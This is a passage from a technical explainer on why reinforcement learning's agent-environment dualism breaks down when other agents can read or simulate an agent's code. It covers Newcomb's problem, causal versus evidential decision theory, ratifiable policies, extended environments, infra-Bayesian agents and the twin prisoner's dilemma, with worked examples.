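# Dualism in reinforcement learning and why it fails when agents can read each other's source code

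## How reinforcement learning separates the agent from its world

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that solve problems in mathematics and programming. The theory divides the world into the agent, which learns and makes decisions, and the environment, which is everything else.

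*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this model dualistic because the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment receives no other information about the agent. The model fits a program alone with a board game, but it fits poorly when the environment contains other agents who can read the program's source code, run a copy of it, or guess what it will do because they resemble it.

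### The loop of actions and percepts

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy, written π, maps the history to the next action or to probabilities over possible next actions. The environment, written ν, gives probabilities over the next percept based on the history and the latest action. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this general form. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard introductory textbook (2018), uses a narrower version that replaces the history with a state, a summary of everything in the past that affects the future.

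The agent's aim is to make its value as large as possible. With r₁, r₂, r₃ for the successive rewards, the value of policy π in environment ν is

V(π, ν) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

E stands for the average over the histories that π and ν can produce together. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the total, so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1. A policy is optimal for ν if no other policy has a higher value in ν.

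*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells. The agent can step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, after which no further reward is available, and γ is 0.9. Let V be the best achievable value from the middle cell, leaving out the rescaling factor. Stepping right gives the reward with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the agent has to try again one step later, so V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives V ≈ 0.976. The same reasoning gives about 0.857 for the left-hand cell, and the best policy is always to step right. The calculation doesn't involve the agent's inner workings, because the 0.8 is a property of the corridor and is the same whether a lookup table, a neural network or a person makes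 the choice.

### Three assumptions inside dualism

Dualism assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions, that choosing an action gives the agent no evidence about the environment, and that the agent's hypotheses about the world don't include the agent itself. Each assumption can fail without the others.

The *actions-only* assumption is built into the definition of ν, which takes the history and the action as inputs but not the policy. The environment responds only to what the agent does, not to the rule or code that produced the action. The assumption still allows an opponent to learn a great deal about the agent by watching it play fifty games, because the opponent is learning from the agent's actions. It fails when others learn about the agent in some other way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example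 of a self-driving car that picks at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using and treat it the same every day, so the experiment favours careful driving. The careful car then goes on sale in large numbers. Drivers read about it or meet other cars of the same type, and some begin to cut it off. Its journeys take longer, although nothing this car did on the road caused the change.

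*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of recommendation systems whose users adapt to the system's known behaviour. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines environments that violate the separation between agent and environment more directly, because they can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations.

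Under the *no-news* assumption, a dualist agent choosing between two actions compares what each would cause. It does not treat its own leaning towards one of them as evidence about how the world already is. Real choices often do provide such evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of looking at cat pictures online, which may be a means of procrastination and also evidence of bad air in the room.

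The *absent-agent* assumption limits what the agent can believe. An agent that is unsure which environment it faces assigns a probability to each candidate and updates the probabilities as percepts come in. Every candidate is a function from histories and actions to percepts. None of them describes the agent, so the agent cannot consider the possibility that the world contains a second copy of it or a file with its code.

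Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, show that this choice of what to model can determine whether the model needs finitely or infinitely many states. They separate a model of the environment, which predicts observations from actions, from a model of the agent, which predicts actions from observations, and from a joint model of the two running together. In their example, the agent's action either resets a hidden bit by a coin toss or holds it fixed, and the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit each time. A model of the environment must cover every sequence of actions, including endless runs of holding, and each further reading can shift the probabilities again, so the model needs infinitely many states. The agent they attach to this environment never holds more than twice before it resets, so a joint model of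 the two needs only finitely many. The dualist uses the environment model, which is larger because it also covers actions that this agent will never take. That generality makes planning possible, since a planner has to predict the results of actions it may not take. The joint model includes the agent but does not predict the results of actions the agent never takes.

### Why chess does no harm to the assumption

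Everitt and colleagues consider dualism accurate for a program that plays chess, Go or video games, and they think this explains why it is so common in AI research. Dualism fits chess because the position after a bishop move is the same whichever program made the move. Both players see the whole board, so a program's preference for a move gives it no new information about the board. The program also occupies no square, so a complete description of chess needs only the pieces, squares and rules.

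A chess program's opponent, whether human or machine, counts as part of the environment but might obtain the program's code. This would not hurt a perfect player. Chess players take turns and see the whole board, so there is an optimal strategy that needs no randomness and works even if the opponent knows it. If the program is imperfect, an opponent with the code could look for a winning line and play it every time. When players move simultaneously, a program may need randomness to avoid being exploited. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses every round to an opponent who has read its code, and Bell and colleagues note that the best policy against such an opponent is to mix the three moves evenly. In all these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate and a program can't benefit from being readable.

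*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the entire game in his head. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, and Alexei looks for the presses that score highest. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no function to feed inputs into, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the world. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can change herself and the world can contain copies of her.

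Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. They represent Alexei mathematically with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable. The difficulty they stress most is how Emmy can choose between actions. The usual way to choose rationally is to take the function from actions to outcomes and pick the action with the best outcome. But Emmy takes only one action, and it is not obvious what "the result of the other action" refers to when that action never happens.

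### A second agent in the environment

Game theory studies several agents at once, and reinforcement learning has a standard way to absorb them. The prisoner's dilemma is a convenient test. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and then collect points, with the first player's points listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
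| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the second player cooperates with some fixed probability q. Cooperating then earns the first player 2q on average, and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by one point whatever q is. This calculation treats the second player as part of the environment, like the slippery floor of the corridor.

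Garrido-Merchán states the general result as a proposition. If we fix all the other agents' policies and average their actions into the environment's probabilities, we get a single-agent problem whose optimal policy is the best response to the others. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, call the resulting one-player world a subjective environment; Meulemans and colleagues call it a personal environment. When every player's policy is a best response to the rest, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, and none of them can gain by changing only its own policy. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

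Dualism still allows cooperation when the two players meet repeatedly. Suppose the second player uses tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the first player's previous move. This strategy responds only to the first player's actions, and its memory of the last move becomes part of the environment's state. Under the formula above, cooperating for ever has a value of 2. Defecting for ever earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which gives a value of 3 − 2γ. The first player therefore does better to cooperate if the discount factor γ is above one half. Alternating between the two moves doesn't beat cooperating in that case either.

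An opponent that learns during play is harder to handle. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the reduction is exact for frozen opponents but fails in any training run where all the agents are changing at once, because each agent's environment then keeps changing. Dualism still holds here, because the environment in the general, history-based form may change over time and, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, can include the learning of other agents. The second player still learns through the first player's actions.

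Now suppose the second player reads the first player's source code, finds that it cooperates with probability p, and then cooperates with the same probability, making its own random draw. For any given p, defecting still earns the first player one point more than cooperating, because the second player's behaviour doesn't depend on which action the first player draws. But it does depend on the first player's policy, so the first player's average payoff over all four outcomes is 1 + p, which rises from 1 for a program that always defects to 2 for one that always cooperates. Fixing the second player's policy is therefore no longer a valid way to compare the first player's policies, because each one produces a separate environment.

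The arithmetic also depends on each player making its random draw independently. Garrido-Merchán remarks that this independence is a property of the sampling code, not of the game. Two identical programs that start from the same random seed would make the same draw, so the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects would never occur.

### Causal and evidential choice

Everitt and colleagues replace the dualist picture with one they call physicalistic. The environment has a hidden state s, which contains information about the agent that the agent itself cannot get at. The hidden state can influence the action a as well as the percept e that follows. Under dualism each action comes with one set of probabilities for what happens next, and the agent picks the action with the best average payoff. Once s is in the picture there are two candidates for those probabilities:

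Causal: P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

Evidential: P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

Here do(a) means setting the action from outside, as an experimenter would, and Σₛ means summing over all possible hidden states. Under causal decision theory, the agent uses the first line. It chooses the action with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause, so it keeps the belief P(s) it had before choosing. Under evidential decision theory, the agent uses the second line. It chooses the action with the best expected outcome given the news that it has taken that action, so it uses P(s | a), the probability of the hidden state given the action. The no-news assumption is equivalent to P(s | a) = P(s). Where it holds, the two theories recommend the same action.

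Causal and evidential reasoning give different answers in the toxoplasmosis problem. In an imagined world, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill, and you must decide whether to pet a kitten. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in five has the parasite, that 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet the kitten, that petting is worth 1 and that the illness costs 10. The causal calculation leaves the risk at 20% either way, so petting scores −1, refraining scores −2, and you pet the kitten. On the evidential calculation, half of those who pet the kitten have the parasite, against about 6% of those who refrain. Petting now scores −4 and refraining about −0.6, so you refrain. Most people find the causal answer more sensible here, since refraining doesn't remove the parasite. Everitt and colleagues include the case to counter the impression left by Newcomb's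 problem, where a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice and the evidential reasoner ends up with more money.

Defenders of causal decision theory argue that an action under an agent's own control should not change its beliefs about things the action does not affect. Defenders of evidential decision theory reply that if an action is more likely in some hidden states than in others, taking it is evidence about the hidden state, even if the action does not affect that state. The evidential rule uses P(s | a), which is undefined when the agent assigns probability zero to action a, so an agent that is certain what it will do cannot evaluate the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant show that the calculation then divides zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

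Nash equilibrium falls on the causal side of this dispute because it is defined by what a player would gain by changing its own strategy "while the others stay fixed". Meulemans and colleagues accordingly trace classical game theory to both decoupled agency (their name for dualism) and causal decision theory. The dispute matters in practice even without near-perfect predictors. Everitt and colleagues argue that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor only has to do somewhat better than chance, as employers do when they judge whether an applicant is trustworthy. A predictor with an AI system's source code could do far better than that.

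### Who decides where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning depends on a line between agent and environment, but that line is less firm than it looks in the usual diagrams. Sutton and Barto place a robot's motors, sensors and reward computation in the environment, even when they are inside its body. Their rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily lies outside it, so the boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. They also let the boundary be drawn in different places for different purposes. In one of their exercises, students consider where to draw it for someone driving a car, whose actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the torque on the tyres, or decisions about where to go.

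The placement of the boundary can change the optimal value function. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) observes that a pre-processing step can often be counted as part of either the agent or the environment, and that the optimal value function differs between these two descriptions of the same problem. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even whether something is an agent depends on the chosen frame of reference. On the account it adopts, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. The paper argues that an observer can settle none of these without a prior commitment, such as which variables to include or what counts as a meaningful goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal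 of setting the room to 20 degrees". The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal definition of such frames, and a proof, to future work.

In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) object to the strict separation for a different reason. People write things in notebooks and tidy their desks before they start work, which reshapes the link between agent and environment instead of taking the world as already in order. The three researchers doubt that reward maximisation alone explains this behaviour. Their objection applies even when no other agent is present, so it is separate from the problem with source code.

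A modeller can sometimes avoid the problem by moving the boundary between agent and environment. When other agents respond to a program's code, the modeller can treat the selection of the program as the action. The environment then responds to an action again, and the players are in what game theorists call a program game. But the decision now belongs to whoever selects the program, and the running program is still in a world that contains its own code. Copies raise a harder question because it is unclear what to put inside the boundary. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as if its decisions controlled both. They answer that it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

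## Newcomb's problem as a learning environment

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a decision whose outcome depends on a prediction of that decision. It is named after the physicist William Newcomb, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you choose, a predictor puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects you to one-box and leaves the box empty if it expects you to two-box.

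Suppose the predictor is right with probability a, whichever choice you make. The evidential values of the two choices, in dollars, are

One-boxing: a × 1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − a) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher value when the predictor's accuracy, a, is above 50.05%. At 90% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The causal calculation gives a different answer because it keeps the probability you gave to the box being full before you chose. If that was one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 whatever the starting probability and the predictor's accuracy. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

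Both calculations assume that you know the rules. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to find out what its actions are worth by trying them.

### One learner, two kinds of predictor

A value-based learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward that follows each action, and updates the estimate after every round. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another to explore. Suppose such a learner plays Newcomb's problem thousands of times, with fresh boxes each round and no knowledge of how the predictor works.

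In the first version of the problem, the predictor foresees each individual action, including exploratory ones, with 90% accuracy. One-boxing then pays $900,000 on average, and two-boxing pays $101,000. Once the learner has tried both a reasonable number of times, its estimate for one-boxing is far higher, and it one-boxes from then on. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, since the probability of each reward depends only on the action. The prediction comes before the action, but that order doesn't affect the learner's averages.

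The learner therefore reaches the evidential answer without using any decision theory. A result from Everitt and colleagues helps explain why. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing if the modeller treats the contents of the box as a hidden state that also influences the action. If the modeller leaves out the hidden state and lists only the probability of each payoff after each action, the causal and evidential calculations agree, and both favour one-boxing. The learner's table of averages is a description of this second kind. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how a modeller should decide, in general, which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

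Now replace this predictor with one that reads the learner's policy before the learner makes its random draw. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p, using a random draw of its own. The average rewards are:

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Rounds with one-boxing | Rounds with two-boxing | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
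| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

Suppose the learner keeps its policy fixed until its estimates are accurate, and then shifts a little probability towards the action that looks better. At p = 0.9, two-boxing looks better by $1,000, so the learner two-boxes slightly more often. The predictor reads the new policy and fills the box less often, which lowers the expected reward for both actions equally. Two-boxing still looks better by $1,000, so the learner keeps shifting until it one-boxes only when it explores, and by then it has lost almost all of its income.

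The actions-only assumption fails here because the contents of the box depend on the policy, not on the action drawn from it. Exploration normally lets a learner compare actions under equal conditions, but here it hides the disadvantage of two-boxing, because a learner that two-boxes while exploring gets a box that the predictor filled in response to its one-boxing policy. Bell and colleagues consider the version in which the predictor reads the policy more realistic for AI, because anyone with a program's source code can work out the probabilities of its actions, even if the program draws them pseudo-randomly.

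### Ratifiable policies

To study such cases in general, Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process. Like a Markov decision process, it has states, actions, a discount factor, and two functions that give the next state and the reward, but both functions also take the agent's policy as an input. Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The box is full with the probability that the policy gives to one-boxing. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing gives 15 if it is full and 5 if it is empty.

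Their main result uses ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best given that the environment has already responded to that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable, because the predictor responds by filling the box, and two-boxing would then pay 15 instead of 10. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because the predictor leaves the box empty, and one-boxing would then pay 0 instead of 5.

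Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner takes the actions with the highest estimated values in the long run, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If the learner settled on a policy that was not ratifiable, some other action would have a higher expected reward under that policy. The estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would move away from the policy. Common methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if they keep a separate estimate for every state and action, never stop exploring, and use suitable learning rates.

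A ratifiable policy exists whenever small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment's response. This condition holds, for example, when a predictor estimates a program's probabilities by running it many times. But a ratifiable policy can be poor. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy earns 5, while the best policy earns 10.

Other problems have several ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues describe a coordination game in which the opponent draws its action from the learner's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a one third of the time are all ratifiable. A learner could therefore settle on b and earn half the available reward. In symmetric games like this one, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium.

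A learner can avoid two-boxing if it stops exploring early enough. Without continued exploration, Bell and colleagues can prove only that all the actions a settled policy still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one that always one-boxes, but a learner with that policy one-boxes only because it has stopped trying two-boxing.

The theorem also leaves open what happens when a policy never settles. One example is an ε-greedy learner whose estimates are simple averages over all past rounds. It takes the action with the highest estimate except in a small share ε of rounds. While it mostly one-boxes, its rare two-boxing rounds yield about 15, so its estimate for two-boxing climbs past 10 and it switches. Regular two-boxing yields only about 5, which soon pulls that estimate back below 10. The estimate for one-boxing has barely moved,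 so the learner switches back. If ε shrinks towards zero, two-boxing takes up a shrinking share of rounds, although the policy never settles. The same learner would stay with two-boxing if it started with a low estimate for one-boxing.

Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies allow both outcomes. They rule out a stable split in which the learner spends, say, a third of its time on each of two deterministic policies that earn different rewards. The learner therefore drifts as the table shows when its estimates keep up with its policy, but a learner with out-of-date estimates can do better by accident.

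### Learners that never settle

Some environments have a ratifiable policy that certain learners cannot reach. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death reads your policy and picks each city with the same probability as you do, and you get 10 if you avoid him and 0 if you don't. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half of the time. An ε-greedy learner always favours one of the cities, so it can never settle on an even mix.

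A softmax learner is more flexible. It gives every action some probability, and lowering a setting called the temperature makes it favour actions with high estimates more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which you get 5 instead of 0 when Death finds you in Aleppo. The ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found it if the temperature fell slowly enough.

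They then constructed the Repellor Problem, in which even a slowly cooling softmax learner fails. It has three actions arranged in a circle, so that a₂ follows a₁, a₃ follows a₂, and a₁ follows a₃. The expected reward for action aᵢ is

π(aᵢ₊₁) + 8,788 · π(aᵢ) · (π(a₁) − ¼) · (π(a₂) − ¼) · (π(a₃) − ¼)

where the second term counts only if all three actions have a probability of at least one quarter. The one ratifiable policy gives each action a probability of one third. Suppose the learner gets close to it, with probabilities of 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32. The expected rewards are then about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88. The action that is already the most likely pays best, so the learner favours it even more and moves away from the even mix.

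Further out, the second term vanishes and each action's reward rises with the probability of its successor. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the best action is a₃, because its successor is a₁. Once a₃ is common, a₂ becomes the best action, and after that a₁. The learner keeps cycling through the actions and doesn't settle on a fixed policy. Bell and colleagues prove that under mild conditions its policy fails to converge with probability 1.

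Bell and colleagues suspect that the same happens in a loss-averse version of rock-paper-scissors, though they have no proof. The opponent chooses its moves with the learner's own probabilities, and the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner cycled between the three moves, and the cycles kept getting longer.

### Planning over several steps

A planner differs from these learners because it starts with a model of the world, and the model can include a hidden state that influences its own actions. Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential decision theory to planners of this kind, which act and observe many times over a fixed lifetime. At each step the planner needs a probability for its next percept eₜ. There are three ways to calculate it:

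Causal: P(eₜ | history, do(aₜ))

Action-evidential: P(eₜ | history, aₜ)

Policy-evidential: P(eₜ | history, aₜ, the rest of the policy)

All three treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state. The evidential theory splits in two because a planner knows its plan for every later situation as well as its next action. If those later choices are more likely in some hidden states than in others, the plan is also evidence. The action-evidential planner considers only "what I do next", as Everitt and colleagues put it, while the policy-evidential planner considers "the kind of agent I am". The causal theory doesn't split because an intervention cuts the link from the hidden state to the action, so actions planned for later carry no information about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same probabilities as intervening on the next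 action.

They programmed all three planners and gave them five problems:

| Problem | Causal | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Newcomb with a contract | Sign, then one-box | Don't sign, one-box | Don't sign, one-box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Indifferent to looking, two-box | Don't look, one-box | Don't look, one-box |
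| Toxoplasmosis | Pet | Don't pet | Don't pet |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | See the doctor, pet | See the doctor, don't pet | Skip the doctor, don't pet |

In the contract problem, the planner can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. The fine outweighs the extra $1,000 from two-boxing, so a causal planner that has signed will one-box, and the predictor can foresee this. With a nearly perfect predictor, the causal planner gets about $700,000 if it signs and about $1,000 if it doesn't. Evidential planners get about $1,000,000 because they one-box without the contract. The causal planner can see that a different disposition would make it richer, but it has to pay for an outside constraint to get one.

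The evidential planners also have a weakness when they can look into the opaque box before choosing. Once they know what is inside, their action is no longer evidence about it, so they would take both boxes. They foresee this and refuse to look, although looking carries no penalty. Everitt and colleagues consider the winning behaviour to be indifferent to looking and then take only the opaque box, which none of the three planners does.

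### The toxoplasmosis objection

In the toxoplasmosis problem, the evidential planners give up the pleasure of petting the kitten and are no healthier for it. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether it obtains the most utility. They accept neither causal nor evidential decision theory as the final answer, because causal planners get less utility in Newcomb's problem and evidential planners get less in the toxoplasmosis problem.

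The two evidential planners act differently in the version with a doctor, who can test for the parasite and remove it for a fee. Everitt and colleagues assign utilities of −4 to the visit, −10 to the illness and 1 to petting a kitten. The policy-evidential planner notes at the outset that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. It treats this as evidence that it is healthy, even though it may never meet a kitten, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential planner updates only when a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor first.

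Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply with the tickle defence. The parasite affects behaviour by making people fond of cats, and you can notice that fondness before you decide. Once you have taken it into account, petting the kitten is no further evidence that you are infected, so you may as well pet it. The reply works only if the parasite acts entirely through feelings that you can observe. That condition is not met in Everitt and colleagues' model, where the agent cannot observe the hidden state.

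Whether a value-based learner pets the kitten depends on what drives its exploration. If it picks actions with a random number generator that the parasite can't affect, infection is equally common after both actions, so petting has the higher average reward and the learner pets the kitten. If the parasite influences the random draws, infection is more common after petting. With the numbers from the earlier example, the learner would then refrain, for the same reason as the evidential planner. Random exploration that the parasite can't affect works like a controlled experiment and gives the causal answer. Random exploration also gives the causal answer when a predictor reads the learner's policy, but in that case the causal answer earns less reward.

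### Environments that run a copy of the agent

The most direct way for a predictor that reads a policy to work out what the agent would do is to run it. Alexander and colleagues define an extended environment as one that takes the whole agent and the history as inputs. Such an environment can give a copy of the agent any made-up history and base the real agent's reward on the copy's action. Newcomblike decision processes are essentially a special case, in which the made-up history differs from the real one only in the latest observation.

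One example is Tempting Button. On each turn, the agent finds a button in the room with probability 0.25. If there is a button, pushing it gives a reward of 1 and leaving it alone gives −1. If there is no button, the agent's action makes no difference, and the environment checks what a copy of the agent would do if there were one. The agent's reward is −1 if the copy would push and 1 if it would not. Always pushing averages −0.5 per turn, while never pushing averages +0.5.

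Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms on this task for 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45, DQN −0.47, A2C −0.50 and PPO −0.24. All four did worse than an agent that chose by coin toss, which would average zero. As in the policy-reading version of Newcomb's problem, whenever the learner can compare two actions, the harmful one gives more reward, and the penalty comes in other rooms, where the learner's actions seem to make no difference.

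Extended environments can also respond to what an agent would do in situations it never reaches. Two agents might act identically in every situation they could reach and differ only in what they would do after a move that neither would make. No ordinary environment can distinguish them, but an extended environment can simulate that unreachable situation and reward only one of them.

Alexander and colleagues use this fact in a modification called the reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the actions in its history. It behaves as before if so, and otherwise repeats one fixed action forever. A real history always passes the check, so the change affects only simulated copies. The researchers tested the modification on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with an added penalty for departing from what the agent would have done if all its past rewards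 had been zero. A second test based the penalty on a copy with half the agent's learning rate. In both tests, the reality check significantly improved the performance of DQN and PPO over 10,000 episodes, with ten repetitions.

Alexander and colleagues describe the check as a form of self-reflection, and they propose measuring how self-reflective an agent is by its average performance across extended environments. But the agents improve simply because a copy that freezes is easy to predict, which makes the environment easy to learn. The programmer built in the response to being simulated, so the agents did not learn it.

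### Infra-Bayesian learners

The learners described so far fail because they score actions, while the environment responds to policies. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that scores whole policies instead. It is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over the hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of its uncertainty without probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

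The agent holds a list of candidate policies, including randomized ones. At each step it computes every candidate's worst-case expected reward, selects the policy with the highest, and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the policy and the action. The agent then updates its hypotheses on what it observes. The update also records the value attached to outcomes that the observation has ruled out, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

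In Aryal and colleagues' test of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy with an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 2α − 1, which adds $10 × (2α − 1) to the expected payoff but gives up the $1. One-boxing is therefore better when α is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it. With Nozick's amounts, the same calculation gives the 50.05% from the start of this section. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the agent chooses correctly once it knows how the predictor works.

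The experiment in which the agent does learn has no predictor. The agent chooses between two levers that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In a risky world, the better lever occasionally causes a catastrophe, a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. Regret is the agent's shortfall against the best policy. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, and a Bayesian agent that correctly expected 99% risky worlds did equally well. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1% had a median regret of about 610 and met a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct expectation.

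The case for learning in Newcomb's problem itself is still theoretical. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats the predicted policy as part of the world's hidden state and assumes a perfect predictor. The agent assigns no probabilities to the prediction, so it considers the worst case. If its action contradicts the prediction, the model removes that branch from the calculation as a logical contradiction. This leaves one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty one. A learner with this hypothesis among its candidates must therefore come to one-box to keep its regret low. The solution depends on someone having supplied a hypothesis that excludes contradictory branches.

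This method can disagree with evidential reasoning, as it does in a problem known as XOR blackmail. Your house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can predict your actions sends you a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. An evidential reasoner who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. But a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $10,000, since payment has no effect on termites. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the policies and refuses.

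The theory fails in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that expects to find the box empty can settle for the $1,000 and never see a full box. It then never acts on its plan for a full box, so nothing contradicts its pessimistic prediction. The theory guarantees good results only under a condition called pseudocausality, which excludes problems where a bad policy differs from the best one only in situations that the bad policy never leads to. The difficulty disappears if the predictor occasionally fills the box by mistake. An agent that takes only the second box whenever it sees the million will then eventually contradict the pessimistic prediction, and over many rounds its results approach the best possible.

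## The prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent

Suppose someone copies a program, puts the two copies in separate rooms and has them play the prisoner's dilemma once, without communicating. The payoffs are the same as before, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The copies have the same code, inputs and random seed, so they will make the same move, and they know it. This game is called the twin prisoner's dilemma, and philosophers disagree about what a copy should do in it.

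The game departs from dualism because each copy's environment includes the other copy, whose move depends on the agent's policy but not on its action. One copy's action has no effect on the other, but both run the same program, so a change to the program that changed one copy's move would also change the other's. The predictor in Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's policy in the same way, because it reads the policy before the agent acts.

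### Lewis's boxes

Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that they are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it. Leaving it earns that prisoner nothing but gives the other $1,000,000. Each prisoner therefore gets the million only if the other leaves the thousand, and nothing they do now can affect the other's choice.

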